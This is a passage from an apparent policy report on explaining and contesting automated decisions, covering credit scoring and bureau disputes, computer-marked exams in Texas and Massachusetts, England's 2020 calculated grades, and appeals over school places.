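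Counterfactuals also assume that everything else stays the same. Someone might open a second card to lower their credit use, since it increases the credit available to them. But the new card adds a recent enquiry and may shorten the average age of their accounts, so they could gain points on one factor and lose points on two. The lender might also raise its cut-off before they reapply. The letter should describe what would have happened on the day of the decision, without promising anything about the next application.

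In a variation on this approach, a German first-instance court, LG Bayreuth, ordered a credit bureau to state what the score would have been without each item of data, with similar items grouped together (*Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall*, 2025). Grouping is important because a model may deduct the same number of points for one unpaid debt as for three. Removing any one of the three would then leave the score unchanged, so each debt would seem not to matter, while removing all three would show their effect.

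A lender could combine these methods in a letter of a few sentences to the applicant with 175 points. It would state the score and the cut-off, then explain that applicants who just passed typically had a longer credit history and had borrowed less of their available credit. It would include the applicant's own details on both, such as an oldest account opened in March 2022 and €4,500 borrowed out of a limit of €5,000, and name the bureau that supplied them. It would also give a lower level of credit use that would have led to approval that day. An applicant who had repaid the €4,500 in the spring would see that the data were out of date.

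### Explaining a school place

The court rulings on explanations come from credit cases, but Article 15 of the GDPR also covers schools when they make automated decisions. Parents mostly want to know why their child did not get into a school they had ranked higher. That question is fairly easy to answer under deferred acceptance.

For each school that the family preferred to the one offered, the authority can tell them the child's priority group, the child's score or lottery number within that group, and the same two facts about the last applicant admitted. Suppose a school has 100 places and admits siblings of current pupils first, then children who live within a kilometre, then everyone else. Siblings take 30 places and nearby children take 50. The remaining 20 go to the third group by lottery, in which higher numbers win, and the last child admitted has number 588. A girl in the third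 group with number 470 missed a place because her number was too low. If she lives 900 metres away, her parents can see that the authority put her in the wrong group.

A letter explaining a school placement should not promise that a better number or a corrected address would have secured the place. For example, suppose three pupils apply to three schools, North, South and West, which have one place each. Dana prefers North, then West. Evan prefers North, then South. Fay prefers South, then North. North ranks Fay first, Evan second and Dana third, and South ranks Evan above Fay. Evan gets North, Fay gets South and Dana gets West.

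The authority then discovers that it had Dana's address wrong and that she should rank above Evan at North, though still below Fay. When it reruns the match, North admits Dana and rejects Evan, who applies to South and displaces Fay. Fay then applies to North, which ranks her above Dana, and Dana ends up at West again. Dana had a stronger claim to North than Evan, the last child admitted there, but correcting the error does not get her the place, and it moves Evan and Fay to their second choices. Such chains may be uncommon, but an authority has to rerun the match with the corrected data before it can tell parents what difference the error made.

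Course placement by a predicted score needs an explanation more like a lender's. If a college requires a 60% chance of passing and the formula gives a student 54%, the letter should state both figures, along with the school grades, test score and years since leaving school used in the estimate. It should also explain that 54% is a forecast based on earlier students. A student who mistakes it for a mark might think someone had assessed their work and found it inadequate, when more than half of students with that estimate would be expected to pass.

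## Contesting a credit decision

A refused applicant can object that the data are wrong, that the data are right but the case is unusual, or that the lender's rule is unfair. Someone who repaid a card in the spring, but whose credit report still shows €4,500 of debt, needs the data corrected. Someone whose form is accurate, but whose severance payment makes the case unusual, needs a person with the authority to make an exception. An exception is inadequate for someone refused over their gender or mother tongue, because the lender will refuse the next applicant like them under the same rule.

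| Route | Who decides | Deadline for an answer | Wrong data | Unusual case | Unfair rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration by the lender | Lender's staff | One month under the GDPR, longer for complex requests; none in US law | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Dispute with a US credit bureau | Bureau, usually following the company that supplied the data | 30 days, sometimes 45 | Yes | No | No |
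| Complaint through the US consumer regulator | The company that the complaint is about | 15 days, or up to 60 | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |
| UK Financial Ombudsman Service | Independent caseworker or ombudsman | None; the lender first gets eight weeks | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Court or equality tribunal | Judge or tribunal | None; often years | Yes, in court | Rarely | Yes, if the rule is illegal |

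### Asking the lender to look again

The lender is usually the best place to start, because it can deal with both wrong data and unusual cases and can grant the loan. Many European borrowers have a right to human intervention at this stage. Most Americans depend on the lender's goodwill, although many card issuers take calls from refused applicants. Regulation B requires a lender that uses credit history to consider, on request, information suggesting that the history misrepresents the applicant, but it doesn't require a person to review that information.

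A lender should give the file to a reviewer who did not make the first decision and who can accept evidence directly from the applicant. If the applicant has a statement showing that the card balance is zero, the reviewer can confirm it with the card company and recalculate the score. Sending the applicant to the credit bureau instead could add a month. The applicant still needs to get the bureau's record corrected, or the next lender may refuse them too.

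### Disputing an entry in a US credit report

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, Americans can dispute an entry with the bureau or with the company that supplied it, known as the furnisher, which is typically a lender or debt collector. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sued Experian over its handling of disputes in January 2025. The CFPB's *First Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Redress, Disgorgement, and Civil Money Penalties* (2025) sets out how a dispute with the bureau works:

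1. The consumer disputes the entry by post, phone, website or app, and can attach evidence such as a bank statement.
2. At Experian, an agent decides whether any documents are conclusive enough to correct the entry immediately. This settles only a minority of disputes.
3. Otherwise, the bureau has five business days to notify the furnisher. It sends a one-page electronic form through e-OSCAR, an online system that bureaus and furnishers share. The form contains the entry as it stands and a three-digit code for the reason for the dispute, sometimes with a short description and the consumer's documents.
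4. The furnisher checks the entry and returns the form with a two-digit code, which tells the bureau to keep, change or delete it.
5. The bureau updates, deletes or keeps the entry. It must correct or delete anything that it finds to be wrong or cannot verify. It has 30 days from receiving the dispute, plus 15 if the consumer sends more relevant information in the meantime.
6. The bureau sends the consumer the result within five business days. A consumer who still disagrees can add a statement to the file.

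If the furnisher changes or deletes the account, e-OSCAR also sends copies to the other bureaus that the furnisher reports to.

The code used to describe a dispute can leave out the customer's reason for it. Suppose someone owed $5,000 and the lender agreed to accept $3,000 as full settlement, but the report still shows a debt. According to the CFPB, Experian's website told people in this position to choose "Account paid in full". Experian then sent the furnisher code 106, a general dispute about the account's status, although its own agents used a specific code for settlements when handling disputes by phone and post. A furnisher's employee who sees only code 106 might find that the customer never paid the full $5,000 and confirm the entry in good faith.

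### Whether anyone looks at the evidence

Long before the lawsuit, the National Consumer Law Center's *Automated Injustice* (2009) made the same criticism of all three big bureaus, accusing them of reducing detailed letters to codes and failing to pass on supporting documents. The CFPB alleges that Experian also accepts answers that cannot be right, such as an overdue amount larger than the total debt, or a first missed payment a month after the customer had paid off the loan. It says Experian sometimes applied preset rules to make such data look consistent without asking the furnisher what had happened. Some consumers then received a letter saying that their entry had been "Updated", with before-and-after pictures of the entry that showed no change.

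The bureaus' staffing makes the criticism plausible. ProPublica (2026) reports that TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes over 38 million items in 2021, or about 220,000 items per worker. If a person had reviewed every item, each review could have lasted only roughly half a minute over a normal working year. TransUnion says it has since added staff but would not give a number.

Experian (2025) calls the lawsuit "completely without merit" and says it investigates every dispute thoroughly and does more than the law requires. The bureaus also told ProPublica that many complaints are illegitimate, including a large number from credit repair companies, which charge people to challenge negative entries. Both sides may be partly right. A high volume of baseless disputes gives a bureau good reason to automate, but people with genuine errors then have to get past a system designed to handle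 baseless ones.

The court has dismissed parts of the case. According to the law firm Orrick (2025), the court rejected the claim that relying on furnishers' answers was an unfair practice in May 2025, because the CFPB had not adequately alleged substantial injury. The CFPB rewrote its complaint, and in October 2025 the court refused to dismiss the new version. The two sides were still gathering evidence in early 2026, according to the CFPB's case page, *Experian Information Solutions, Inc*. The court had not yet decided whether the allegations were true.

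### How many credit files contain errors

The most careful American study is now old; the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published it in 2012. In it, 1,001 randomly selected people went through their three credit reports with a trained helper and disputed anything that looked wrong and might matter. The FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) summarises the results: 26% found such an error, 21% had a report changed after a dispute, and 13% saw a change in their score. For 5%, the score rose enough to move them into a better risk category, which might have got them a cheaper car loan.

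CDIA, the bureaus' trade association, quotes the 5% figure as evidence that reports are accurate. That figure is more useful for estimating how often errors change the terms of a loan, and the 21% figure for estimating how often a file needs correcting. Neither is exact, because the study counted an error as confirmed only if the bureau changed the entry. If bureaus wrongly rejected some disputes, the true rates were higher.

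More recent figures come from surveys that did not verify the errors people reported. For *Credit Checkup* (2024), Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, asked volunteers to look at their credit reports. Of those who obtained their reports, 44% found at least one error and 27% found an error about a debt. People who suspect a problem are probably more likely to volunteer. In the organisation's representative survey of 2,087 adults in October 2023, only 11% of those who had ever checked a report said they had spotted an error. The two results differ too much to show whether credit files have improved since 2012.

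### Complaining to a regulator or an ombudsman

Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, found her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan on her credit reports. It had lowered her score by about 85 points. ProPublica reports that she disputed the debt with the credit bureaus twice and then complained through the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. All three credit bureaus replied that they had verified the debt, without addressing her documents. She sent another dispute by certified mail, with a letter in which the loan's account manager confirmed that she did not owe the money. TransUnion replied by postcard that it did not believe the request came from her.

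The CFPB cannot overrule the bureaus, because it forwards a complaint to the bureau, which decides what to do. The bureau has 15 days to respond, or 60 if it asks for more time. Someone who goes through a 45-day dispute and then a 60-day complaint can wait three and a half months, which is too long for most house purchases.

The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, 5.8 million of them about credit reports and similar consumer reports, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). Companies said they had provided a remedy other than money in 40% of the credit reporting complaints and paid money in 0.02%. For personal loan complaints, they offered money in 3% and another remedy in 4%, but these complaints cover every kind of loan problem, so the figures don't show how refused applicants fared.

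The 40% figure combines very different rates at the three bureaus. ProPublica found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024 but less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate had roughly halved by October 2025, while Equifax's did not fall similarly. Yet the CFPB counts 2.1 million complaints that the three bureaus closed with a non-monetary remedy in 2025, up from 1.3 million the year before. Nearly all of the 2025 remedies must have come from Equifax and TransUnion.

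ProPublica connects the declines to the Trump administration's cuts at the CFPB, and points out that Equifax had agreed to a binding order to reform its dispute process. The CFPB says companies had been using different definitions of a remedy, and it has issued a new manual to standardise them. Different definitions might explain why one bureau's rate is lower than another's, but they explain Experian's sudden drop less convincingly, unless Experian changed its definition at the same time.

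Complaining has also become harder. *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports that the CFPB blames credit repair firms and social media influencers for the surge in complaints. The agency now tells people they must dispute an entry with the credit bureau before they complain, and it is considering letting credit bureaus send back complaints from people who have not. But the credit bureaus' records may not show who has already filed a dispute. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) found that about 90% of the people who complained about the three credit bureaus said they had already tried to fix the problem. From 2024 to mid-2025, Experian confirmed a prior dispute at about that rate, but Equifax confirmed one in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%.

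In Britain, a customer can take a complaint about a credit decision to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is independent of the lender. The customer must complain to the lender first and has six months after its final response to go to the service. A caseworker reads the evidence from both sides and proposes an outcome. Either side can then ask an ombudsman for a final decision, which binds the lender if the customer accepts it. The service can order compensation or require the lender to correct what it reported to a credit bureau. It generally leaves lenders to judge which risks to take, so a refused applicant can realistically expect a fairer second look at the application.

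The service's overall lending figures are a poor guide to refusals, because many complaints come from borrowers who cannot afford the repayments and say the lender should never have approved the loan.

### Going to court

A court can examine all the evidence, but it decides whether someone broke the law, and a harsh refusal can be legal. Americans generally must sue over a violation of the Fair Credit Reporting Act within two years of discovering it and within five years of when it occurred.

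Two 2023 appeal rulings described by Consumer Reports show how much a consumer's case can depend on the kind of error. In *Sessa v. TransUnion*, the credit bureau had reported that a woman owed almost $20,000 on a car lease, but she said the lease did not require her to pay it. The court held that consumers can sue over information that is objectively and readily verifiable, even if the bureau accurately copied it from the furnisher, the company that supplied it. In *Milgram v. JPMorgan Chase*, an employee had opened a credit card in her employer's name and was later convicted of identity theft. The bank still held the employer responsible because the card bills had regularly been paid from the employer's bank accounts. The court held that consumers can sue a furnisher only if its investigation was unreasonable, and found the bank's investigation reasonable.

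Courts can also deal with errors that no one would discover by reading their credit report. Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit* reports a class action over a 2022 coding error that caused Equifax to send lenders wrong scores for three weeks. A person's score could have been wrong even if all their listed debts were correct.

The main drawback is time. Sheppard sued the bureaus in January 2026, nearly a year after she began trying to remove the loan. A German bank turned OQ down in July 2018, and she did not get a ruling on what Schufa had to explain until late 2025.

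### The Finnish ruling on group statistics

In July 2015 Svea Ekonomi, a consumer lender, refused a customer in Finland credit for an online purchase. It scored the customer on gender, age, language and place of residence, without assessing the customer's own finances. The company's facts were correct, but it had judged the customer by how other people with the same characteristics had behaved, so correcting the credit file would not have changed the decision.

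Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal, which prohibited the company from repeating the practice (decision 216/2017, 21 March 2018). Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* explains that the tribunal found direct multiple discrimination, meaning that the score disadvantaged the customer because of several protected grounds and their combined effect. The tribunal also set a fine of €100,000, payable only if the company continued the practice.

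The data protection ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to change how it processed data for credit assessments and to explain its automated decision to a person who had complained, according to the European Data Protection Board's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*. FIN-FSA, Finland's financial regulator, later reminded banks that they are responsible for the legality of their lending process even when they buy credit scores from someone else. A lender therefore cannot answer a complaint about an unfair score by referring the applicant to the credit bureau that supplied it.

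The ruling came more than two and a half years after the refusal, but it applied to every later applicant. Equinet reports that the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman called it the first legal decision on discrimination in automated lending, but said the practice was not exceptional.

A lending rule can be questionable without discriminating against a protected group. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) discusses models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Suppose a lender could have used any of 100 such models, and 52 would refuse an applicant while 48 would approve. A refusal would depend largely on which model the lender happened to pick. The paper recommends telling applicants how far the models disagree about them. That would give this applicant a good argument for human review, but none of the usual ways to contest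 a credit decision is designed to address it.

### Who does not challenge

The CFPB found in 2021 that people with disputed accounts on their credit reports tended to be younger and have lower scores, and more often lived in areas where most residents were Black or Hispanic. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues report on credit report disputes* (2021) gives two of the CFPB's possible explanations. People with low scores may have more errors in their files, or they may check their files more often because a refusal of credit comes with a notice of their right to a free report.

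A group can have a high dispute rate even when many of its errors go undisputed. Suppose 10% of one group have a serious error and half of them dispute it, while 2% of another group have one and all of them dispute it. The first group has the higher dispute rate, 5% compared with 2%, but another 5% of its members have an error they don't dispute.

Many people never notice an error. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* points out that applicants typically know only the facts they entered themselves, while the lender may also use records from elsewhere. Others notice an error but give up on correcting it. The FTC interviewed 121 people about a year after the credit bureaus had left at least one of their disputed entries unchanged. Of these, 84 still thought an entry was wrong, and half of those planned to drop the matter. The most common reasons were that the error was unimportant or that they were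 not interested in pursuing it, but lack of time was also common.

Filters against abuse can block complaints from some of the people who persist. In 2025, companies returned about 469,800 complaints to the CFPB on suspicion of fraud, and a single bureau accounted for more than 90% of them. ProPublica notes that the CFPB and a congressional subcommittee had found that the bureaus dismissed legitimate complaints because their methods for detecting third parties were too broad. Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) describes a related problem with software that rejects batches of complaints containing similar phrases. Such software could reject legitimate complaints, since people who don't know each other may well send similar letters if they use a chatbot to draft them.

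Complaints give a lender a distorted picture of its mistakes. Applicants can recognise a paid debt that still appears as unpaid, but they are much less likely to complain about a faulty rule they cannot see. A lender therefore shouldn't treat a low number of complaints as evidence that its refusals are right. When a successful complaint reveals a fault, such as software that misreads settled debts, the lender can search its records for other refusals with the same fault and reopen them without waiting for those applicants to complain.

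## Rechecking machine-scored exams and calculated grades

Students who doubt an exam mark can ask for the exam to be marked again. In 2020, when the pandemic stopped exams, several authorities issued grades calculated from statistics and teachers' judgments. Students who disagreed with these grades had no exam to re-mark, so they had to dispute the data or the formula.

### How a computer marks an essay

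Since December 2023, a computer program has marked most of the written answers on the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), which Texas gives its pupils. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) explains how the program does this.

The agency first tries out each question on pupils. Educators agree on marks for a sample of the answers, and human markers learn the scale from these examples. The main essay earns up to three points for developing and organising ideas and up to two for language. The program is trained on the trial answers and the marks that people gave them. The agency then tests it on answers it has not processed before. To pass, it must agree with human markers as often as they agree with each other, and its marks must have a similar spread to theirs. Because the test measures agreement, a program that copies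 a mistake most markers share would still pass.

In the real exam, the program marks every answer and calculates a confidence score for whether a person would give the same mark. A person also marks low-confidence answers, which are often on the border between two marks, and answers that are nearly blank, copy the reading passage or use words missing from the training answers. People re-mark at least a quarter of all answers, and their marks replace the program's. People mark all the answers in the Spanish versions of the tests.

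The agency also uses the human marks to monitor the program. How well this works depends on how many of the human-marked answers it picks at random. If most of them are unusual or were scored by the program with low confidence, the agency learns little about the answers that the program scored with high confidence.

### Second marks in Texas

A school district or parent who doubts a mark can ask for a person to re-mark the answer. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that districts made 21,620 requests in spring 2025 and 64,489 in spring 2026. More than 13,300 reading scores went up in 2026, about 21% of the requests. The state reports 2,758 requests for spring 2024, but it must be counting something different from Dallas, which says it alone sent in more than 4,600 answers that year.

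San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports that more than 3.2 million pupils took the reading tests in spring 2026, and that marks changed on fewer than 0.5% of the written answers. This figure is not an error rate, because rescoring was requested for only about 2% of the tests and nobody knows how many of the other marks would have changed if rescored.

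The share of requests that succeed also doesn't measure the error rate. Districts choose answers whose marks look too low, and a recheck in Texas can raise a mark but not lower it. Suppose a second marker gives the same mark half the time, a higher one a quarter of the time and a lower one just as often. The first marks are then neither too harsh nor too generous on average, but 25% of requests would succeed even if districts picked answers at random. The statewide success rates, 28% by July 2025 and 21% in 2026, could therefore come from ordinary disagreement between markers.

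According to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), 35% of the 5,420 tests Dallas submitted that year came back higher. Among its roughly 450 third-grade tests, taken by pupils aged about eight or nine, the figure was 85%. Nearly 40% of those cases rose by at least four points on a 10-point scale. Across the state, about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted went up. The agency attributes changed marks to the difficulty of marking writing consistently, but that would not obviously affect third grade so much more than other grades.

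Of the scores that rose in 2026, a computer had given 58% of the original marks and people had given 42%. Because the computer marks about three quarters of the answers, a larger share of the marks given by people was raised. But people had also received the borderline and unusual answers, which are the hardest to mark, so the figures don't show that people mark worse than the computer does.

A group of districts challenged the computer marking in court and lost in July 2025. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that a changed mark shows that the program and a person disagreed, but not necessarily which was right. This is a fair point about a single essay but a weaker answer to the third-grade results, which a panel of experts could have investigated by marking a random sample without seeing either score.

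Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas submitted tests from 59 students for rechecking, and 22 students received higher marks. Seven of them went from failing English to passing, so some no longer had to take a remedial class. The new marks arrived weeks after the school year had ended.

### A zero that should have been a six

Massachusetts also trains a scoring program on essays that people have marked. In 2025, people re-marked 10% of the essays as a check. In mid-July, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some pupils' scores did not fit their essays and told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, re-marked three essays. One score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6.

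The district told the state education department, whose contractor, Cognia, traced the problem to a temporary technical fault and arranged for new scores. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) puts the total at about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, in 145 districts. The department described this as one or two students per district, but the average is almost ten essays per district.

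If the department chose the 10% at random, the human markers probably read about 140 of the faulty essays among 75,000. Even if every one produced a disagreement, the overall rate of agreement would have fallen by less than 0.2 percentage points, which would not have looked unusual to someone watching that rate. A rule that sent a supervisor every essay with a gap of four or more points between the machine and human scores could have revealed the fault from a handful of essays.

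The teacher could find it because schools receive the essays along with the scores. Teachers also know how their pupils normally write, unlike a contractor's marker. But this check happens only if someone decides to read the essays in July.

### One human reader and one machine reader

Applicants to Virginia Tech, a public university in the United States, write four short essays. Until 2025, two people scored each essay on a 12-point scale, and a third person read it if their scores differed by more than four points. Under the system that Virginia Tech (2025) announced for the next admissions round, one person and one AI model score each essay, and a second person reads it if the scores differ by more than two points.

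A three-point gap, which the old rule would have ignored, now brings in another reader. The university says the AI only confirms the human score and that staff make all admission decisions.

This rule can catch errors in scores the AI rated as high-confidence, which a person in Texas might never see. At Virginia Tech a person reads every essay, so an AI score that is far too low should stand out. Such a rule would have caught the Lowell essay immediately. It does not catch an essay that the person and the AI misjudge in the same way, which could well happen when the AI has learned from past human scores.

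Pairing a computer with a human reader also costs more than the Texas method, because at least one person must read each essay. *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* (Gecker, 2025) quotes an official who expects to save at least 8,000 hours. With 57,622 applicants, four essays each and two minutes per reading, replacing one human reader per essay saves about 7,700 hours, minus the time spent on essays that need a second human reader. New Jersey once had both a computer and a person score each piece of writing in its state tests, and a second person scored it if the two scores differed widely. According to Government Technology, the state later began to rely more on the computer alone.

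In a policy statement of April 2024, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, said that AI cannot be the sole marker of students' work in the qualifications it regulates, because its rules require human judgment in marking. It was also concerned about bias, inaccuracy and the difficulty of explaining how an AI system had reached a mark. Exam boards may still use AI to support human markers, for example to check the quality of their marking. The Texas method would probably break Ofqual's rules, since no person marks most answers. An exam board planning a new system should check whether Ofqual has since revised the statement.

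### England's calculated grades in 2020

Ofqual had already seen an automated grading system go badly when students had no useful way to challenge it. After the government cancelled the summer exams in March 2020, schools sent the exam boards the grade that teachers thought each student would have achieved in each subject, along with a ranking of the students in that subject from strongest to weakest.

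The teachers' grades were too generous overall, as Ofqual had expected. About 38% of entries for A-levels, the exams that decide most university places, would have received an A or A*, compared with about 25% in 2019. Each teacher may have reasonably guessed what a student could achieve on a good day, but some students do worse than that in a real exam.

For larger classes, Ofqual therefore ignored the teachers' grades and used their ranking. It calculated the share of students at a school who should receive each grade in a subject as

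*P* = *C* + *r* × (*q* − *p*)

where *C* is the share who got that grade at the school in recent years. National data supply *q*, the share one would expect from this year's students given their earlier exam results, and *p*, the same for the school's past students. The last term, *r*, is the fraction of this year's students whose earlier results Ofqual could find.

Suppose 10% of a school's past chemistry students got the top grade. This year's class is slightly stronger, so *q* is 14% and *p* is 12%, and Ofqual has earlier results for 80% of the class. The formula gives 10 + 0.8 × (14 − 12) = 11.6%, or about three students in a class of 25. The three students their teachers ranked highest get the top grade, and the fourth does not, even if she would have earned it in the exam.

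A school's past results are a poor guide when the class is very small, because one brilliant student can change the percentages a lot. Ofqual used teachers' grades alone for classes of up to about five students, and a mixture of teachers' grades and statistics for classes of about five to 15. It also took earlier years into account when calculating class size.

The method was statistically sensible, but its result was unfair. Students in small classes, which are more common in private schools, kept the generous grades. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools but by only 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges, which tend to have large classes.

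When students received their A-level results on 13 August, 39.1% of grades were lower than their teachers had proposed, and only 2.2% were higher. Most of the lowered grades were down by one grade, but about 3.5% of all grades were down by two or more.

### What students could appeal

Students could not appeal to an exam board themselves and had to persuade their school to do it. The school could argue that it had sent the wrong data, or that the board had used the wrong data or failed to follow the procedure. Shortly before results day, Ofqual clarified that a school could also argue that its past results were a poor guide to that year's students, for example because a boys' school had begun to admit girls or because the year group was unusually able.

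Nobody could appeal against the teachers' grades or the ranking, although students could complain about bias or discrimination. Ofqual reasoned that teachers knew the students and an outsider could not judge better. This left the fourth chemistry student with almost nothing to argue, because the data were correct, the board had followed the formula, and she could not dispute her place in the ranking. She objected that she deserved the top grade, but no one was responsible for considering that objection.

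The grounds for appeal were suited to correcting mistakes in the records, but most of the likely mistakes came from the method. A formula that awards three top grades to a class of 25 will be wrong about some classes even when every number it uses is correct. An appeal system for such grades needs to let a reviewer consider other evidence, such as coursework, and give the student a different grade without taking that grade from a classmate.

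Two days before the results, the government announced that students could appeal using their marks in mock exams, the practice papers that schools set before the real exams. Schools had run the mocks in different ways, and some students had not taken them. Ofqual published criteria for the mock appeals on 15 August and withdrew them the same evening.

On 17 August, Ofqual and the government abandoned the calculated grades. Students received the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one. By then there had been protests, and universities had turned away students who had missed the grades in their offers. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, acknowledged the distress and the loss of public confidence, and later told a parliamentary committee that it had been a mistake to think the public would accept such a system. The reversal was only roughly fair. Four days was far too little time to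 examine hundreds of thousands of lowered grades, so the generous grades stood along with the accurate ones.

Britain's data protection regulator said in a statement at the time that Ofqual maintained it had not taken automated decisions, because teachers and exam board staff had been involved. The teachers' part seems too small to count as meaningful human involvement, since they supplied the ranking but had no authority to change the grade the formula produced.

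### The International Baccalaureate and Norway

The International Baccalaureate (IB), which runs a school-leaving diploma taught in many countries, also cancelled its May 2020 exams. It gave more than 170,000 students grades based on their coursework, their teachers' predictions and a factor for each school. The factor reflected how earlier students' predictions and coursework had compared with their exam results.

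The IB had one advantage over Ofqual, because its examiners had marked the coursework. A student who doubted that mark could point to work that someone could reread. But a re-mark could not show whether the school's past results were a fair guide to that student's performance.

On 7 August 2020, the Norwegian data protection authority, Datatilsynet, notified the IB that it intended to order the organisation to correct the grades it had calculated. In the authority's preliminary view, a grade should show what the student had achieved, so a grade that depended on how earlier students at the same school had done was unfair and inaccurate as personal data. The authority also found that the IB had been too secretive about its method.

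Ten days later, on the day of the English reversal, the IB gave coursework more weight and raised some grades without lowering any. It is hard to say how much the Norwegian notice contributed, because students and schools in many countries were already protesting.

Datatilsynet's argument resembles the Finnish ruling against the lender that had judged a customer by group statistics. Under it, the English chemistry student could have challenged the method, which Ofqual's grounds of appeal did not allow. But Datatilsynet had only given advance notice of an order, and its reasoning may go too far. Any grade forecast relies on how other students did, so a strict reading would rule out every statistical method and leave only the teachers' generous estimates.

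### Who notices an error and who can report it

In Lowell and Dallas, people outside the marking system exposed the problem, although both states had human markers checking the computer. Routine checks can work better. Each year, Texas reviews answers in which pupils type just a number, word or phrase, which the essay program does not mark. About 27,200 students gained credit from this review in 2026, according to *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* (Menchaca, 2026). That is twice as many improvements as districts' requests produced for written answers, and nobody had to ask or pay for the review. Short answers are easier to review because an expert who decides that an unexpected phrase is correct can give credit to everyone who typed it.

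Parents have much less chance of getting an essay score corrected, because the period for reporting errors is nearly over or has already ended by the time they see the score. The Texas dates in the table come from a Texas Education Agency (2026) bulletin about its December exams, and the Massachusetts dates come from the *2026 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* (2026) of the state's education department (DESE).

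| Event | Texas, December 2025 exams | Massachusetts, spring 2026 exams |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting period opens for districts | 15 January | 5 August |
| Families can see results online | 28 January | 14 August |
| Reporting period closes | 29 January | 10 August |

A Texas family had a day to read the result and persuade the district to act. In Massachusetts, the correction period closed four days before families could see the results, and the official results do not include later corrections. Schools there can also share the early results only with their own staff, so a teacher cannot ask a parent whether a score seems wrong. Massachusetts DESE's *MCAS Early Release Data* (2026), a set of training slides, lists the problems to report through the state's online tool, such as wrong student numbers and duplicate records, but even after the events in Lowell it does not list essay scores that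 look wrong.

The other obstacle in Texas is money. The Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events* states that the district must supply a purchase order and pays $50 for each request that does not raise the score. At that price, Dallas would owe about $176,000 for the 65% of its 2025 requests that did not raise a score. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reports that Arlington, another Texas district, spent over $200,000 on more than 4,000 tests, although that seems to be the fee before any refunds. Districts have a reason to risk the fee because the scores affect their schools' state ratings, but families have to weigh it against their own budgets. The principal of Thomas Jefferson High School, where most students come from low-income families, thinks parents there are unlikely to put up $50 for a recheck.

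A hypothetical example shows what happens when rechecks depend on families' requests. Two schools have 100 pupils each, and the computer has marked ten essays too low at each school. A recheck always gives the correct mark and costs $50 unless the mark rises. Parents at the first school have money to spare and are used to questioning officials.

| | First school | Second school |
|---|---|---|
| Essays marked too low | 10 | 10 |
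| Requests | 30 | 3 |
| Marks corrected | 8 | 2 |
| Share of requests that succeed | 27% | 67% |
| Fees paid | $1,100 | $50 |
| Essays still marked too low | 2 | 8 |

The computer treated the schools equally, but after the rechecks the second school has four times as many wrong marks as the first. Refunding the fee does not solve this, because a family must be able to afford to lose $50 before it can ask. Abolishing the fee would help, but pupils who assume the computer is right would still not ask. An official might also misread the 67% success rate as a sign that the second school has worse marking, when its families ask only if they are almost certain that a mark is wrong.

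A Texas law, House Bill 8, requires people to rescore certain reading tests, even if no one requests it, starting in the 2027–28 school year. The state started early, with the December 2025 exams, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. A person now marks a student's essay again whenever the student is one point short of the next performance level.

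This means that the students most likely to benefit from one extra point don't need money or confidence to get a recheck. It can miss larger errors, because a student who wrongly gets zero for an essay may end up several points below the next level. To find these errors, the state could also re-mark a random sample from every school and investigate each large difference. It could then recheck all the essays that the same fault might have affected, including those of students who never asked for a recheck.

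## Appealing a school place

A popular school has limited places, so an official who corrects a mistake in one child's favour may have to take a place from another child or create an extra one. Texas, by contrast, can raise one pupil's essay mark without lowering anyone else's.

### One wrong score and three schools

Suppose three schools, Hill, Lake and Mill, have one seat each and admit the applicant with the highest score. Amina, Ben and Chloe all prefer Hill, then Lake, then Mill. Amina scored 90, Ben 80 and Chloe 70, but a clerk entered Amina's score as 75.

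The authority uses deferred acceptance. All three pupils apply to Hill, which keeps Ben because his 80 is the highest score on file. Amina and Chloe then apply to Lake. Lake keeps Amina, and Chloe goes to Mill. With the correct score, Hill keeps Amina, Lake keeps Ben and Chloe still goes to Mill. Because of the clerk's mistake, Amina lost her first choice and Ben got a better place than he should have, but Chloe's place was unaffected.

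If the clerk had entered 85, the mistake would have harmed nobody, but a 65 would have dropped Amina to Mill and moved Chloe up to Lake, so correcting it would affect all three. Unlike in Dana's case, the right score is certain to get the wronged child into her first choice, because everyone ranks the schools in the same order.

### Repairing the mistake after offers are out

If the authority finds the error before it sends offers, it can rerun the match without withdrawing a place from anyone. Once Ben has his offer, every remedy has a drawback. That is a good reason to let families check the recorded scores and addresses before offers go out.

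| Remedy | Amina | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Lake | Hill | Mill |
| Rerun the match | Hill | Lake | Mill |
| Add a seat at Hill and leave Lake's seat empty | Hill | Hill | Mill |
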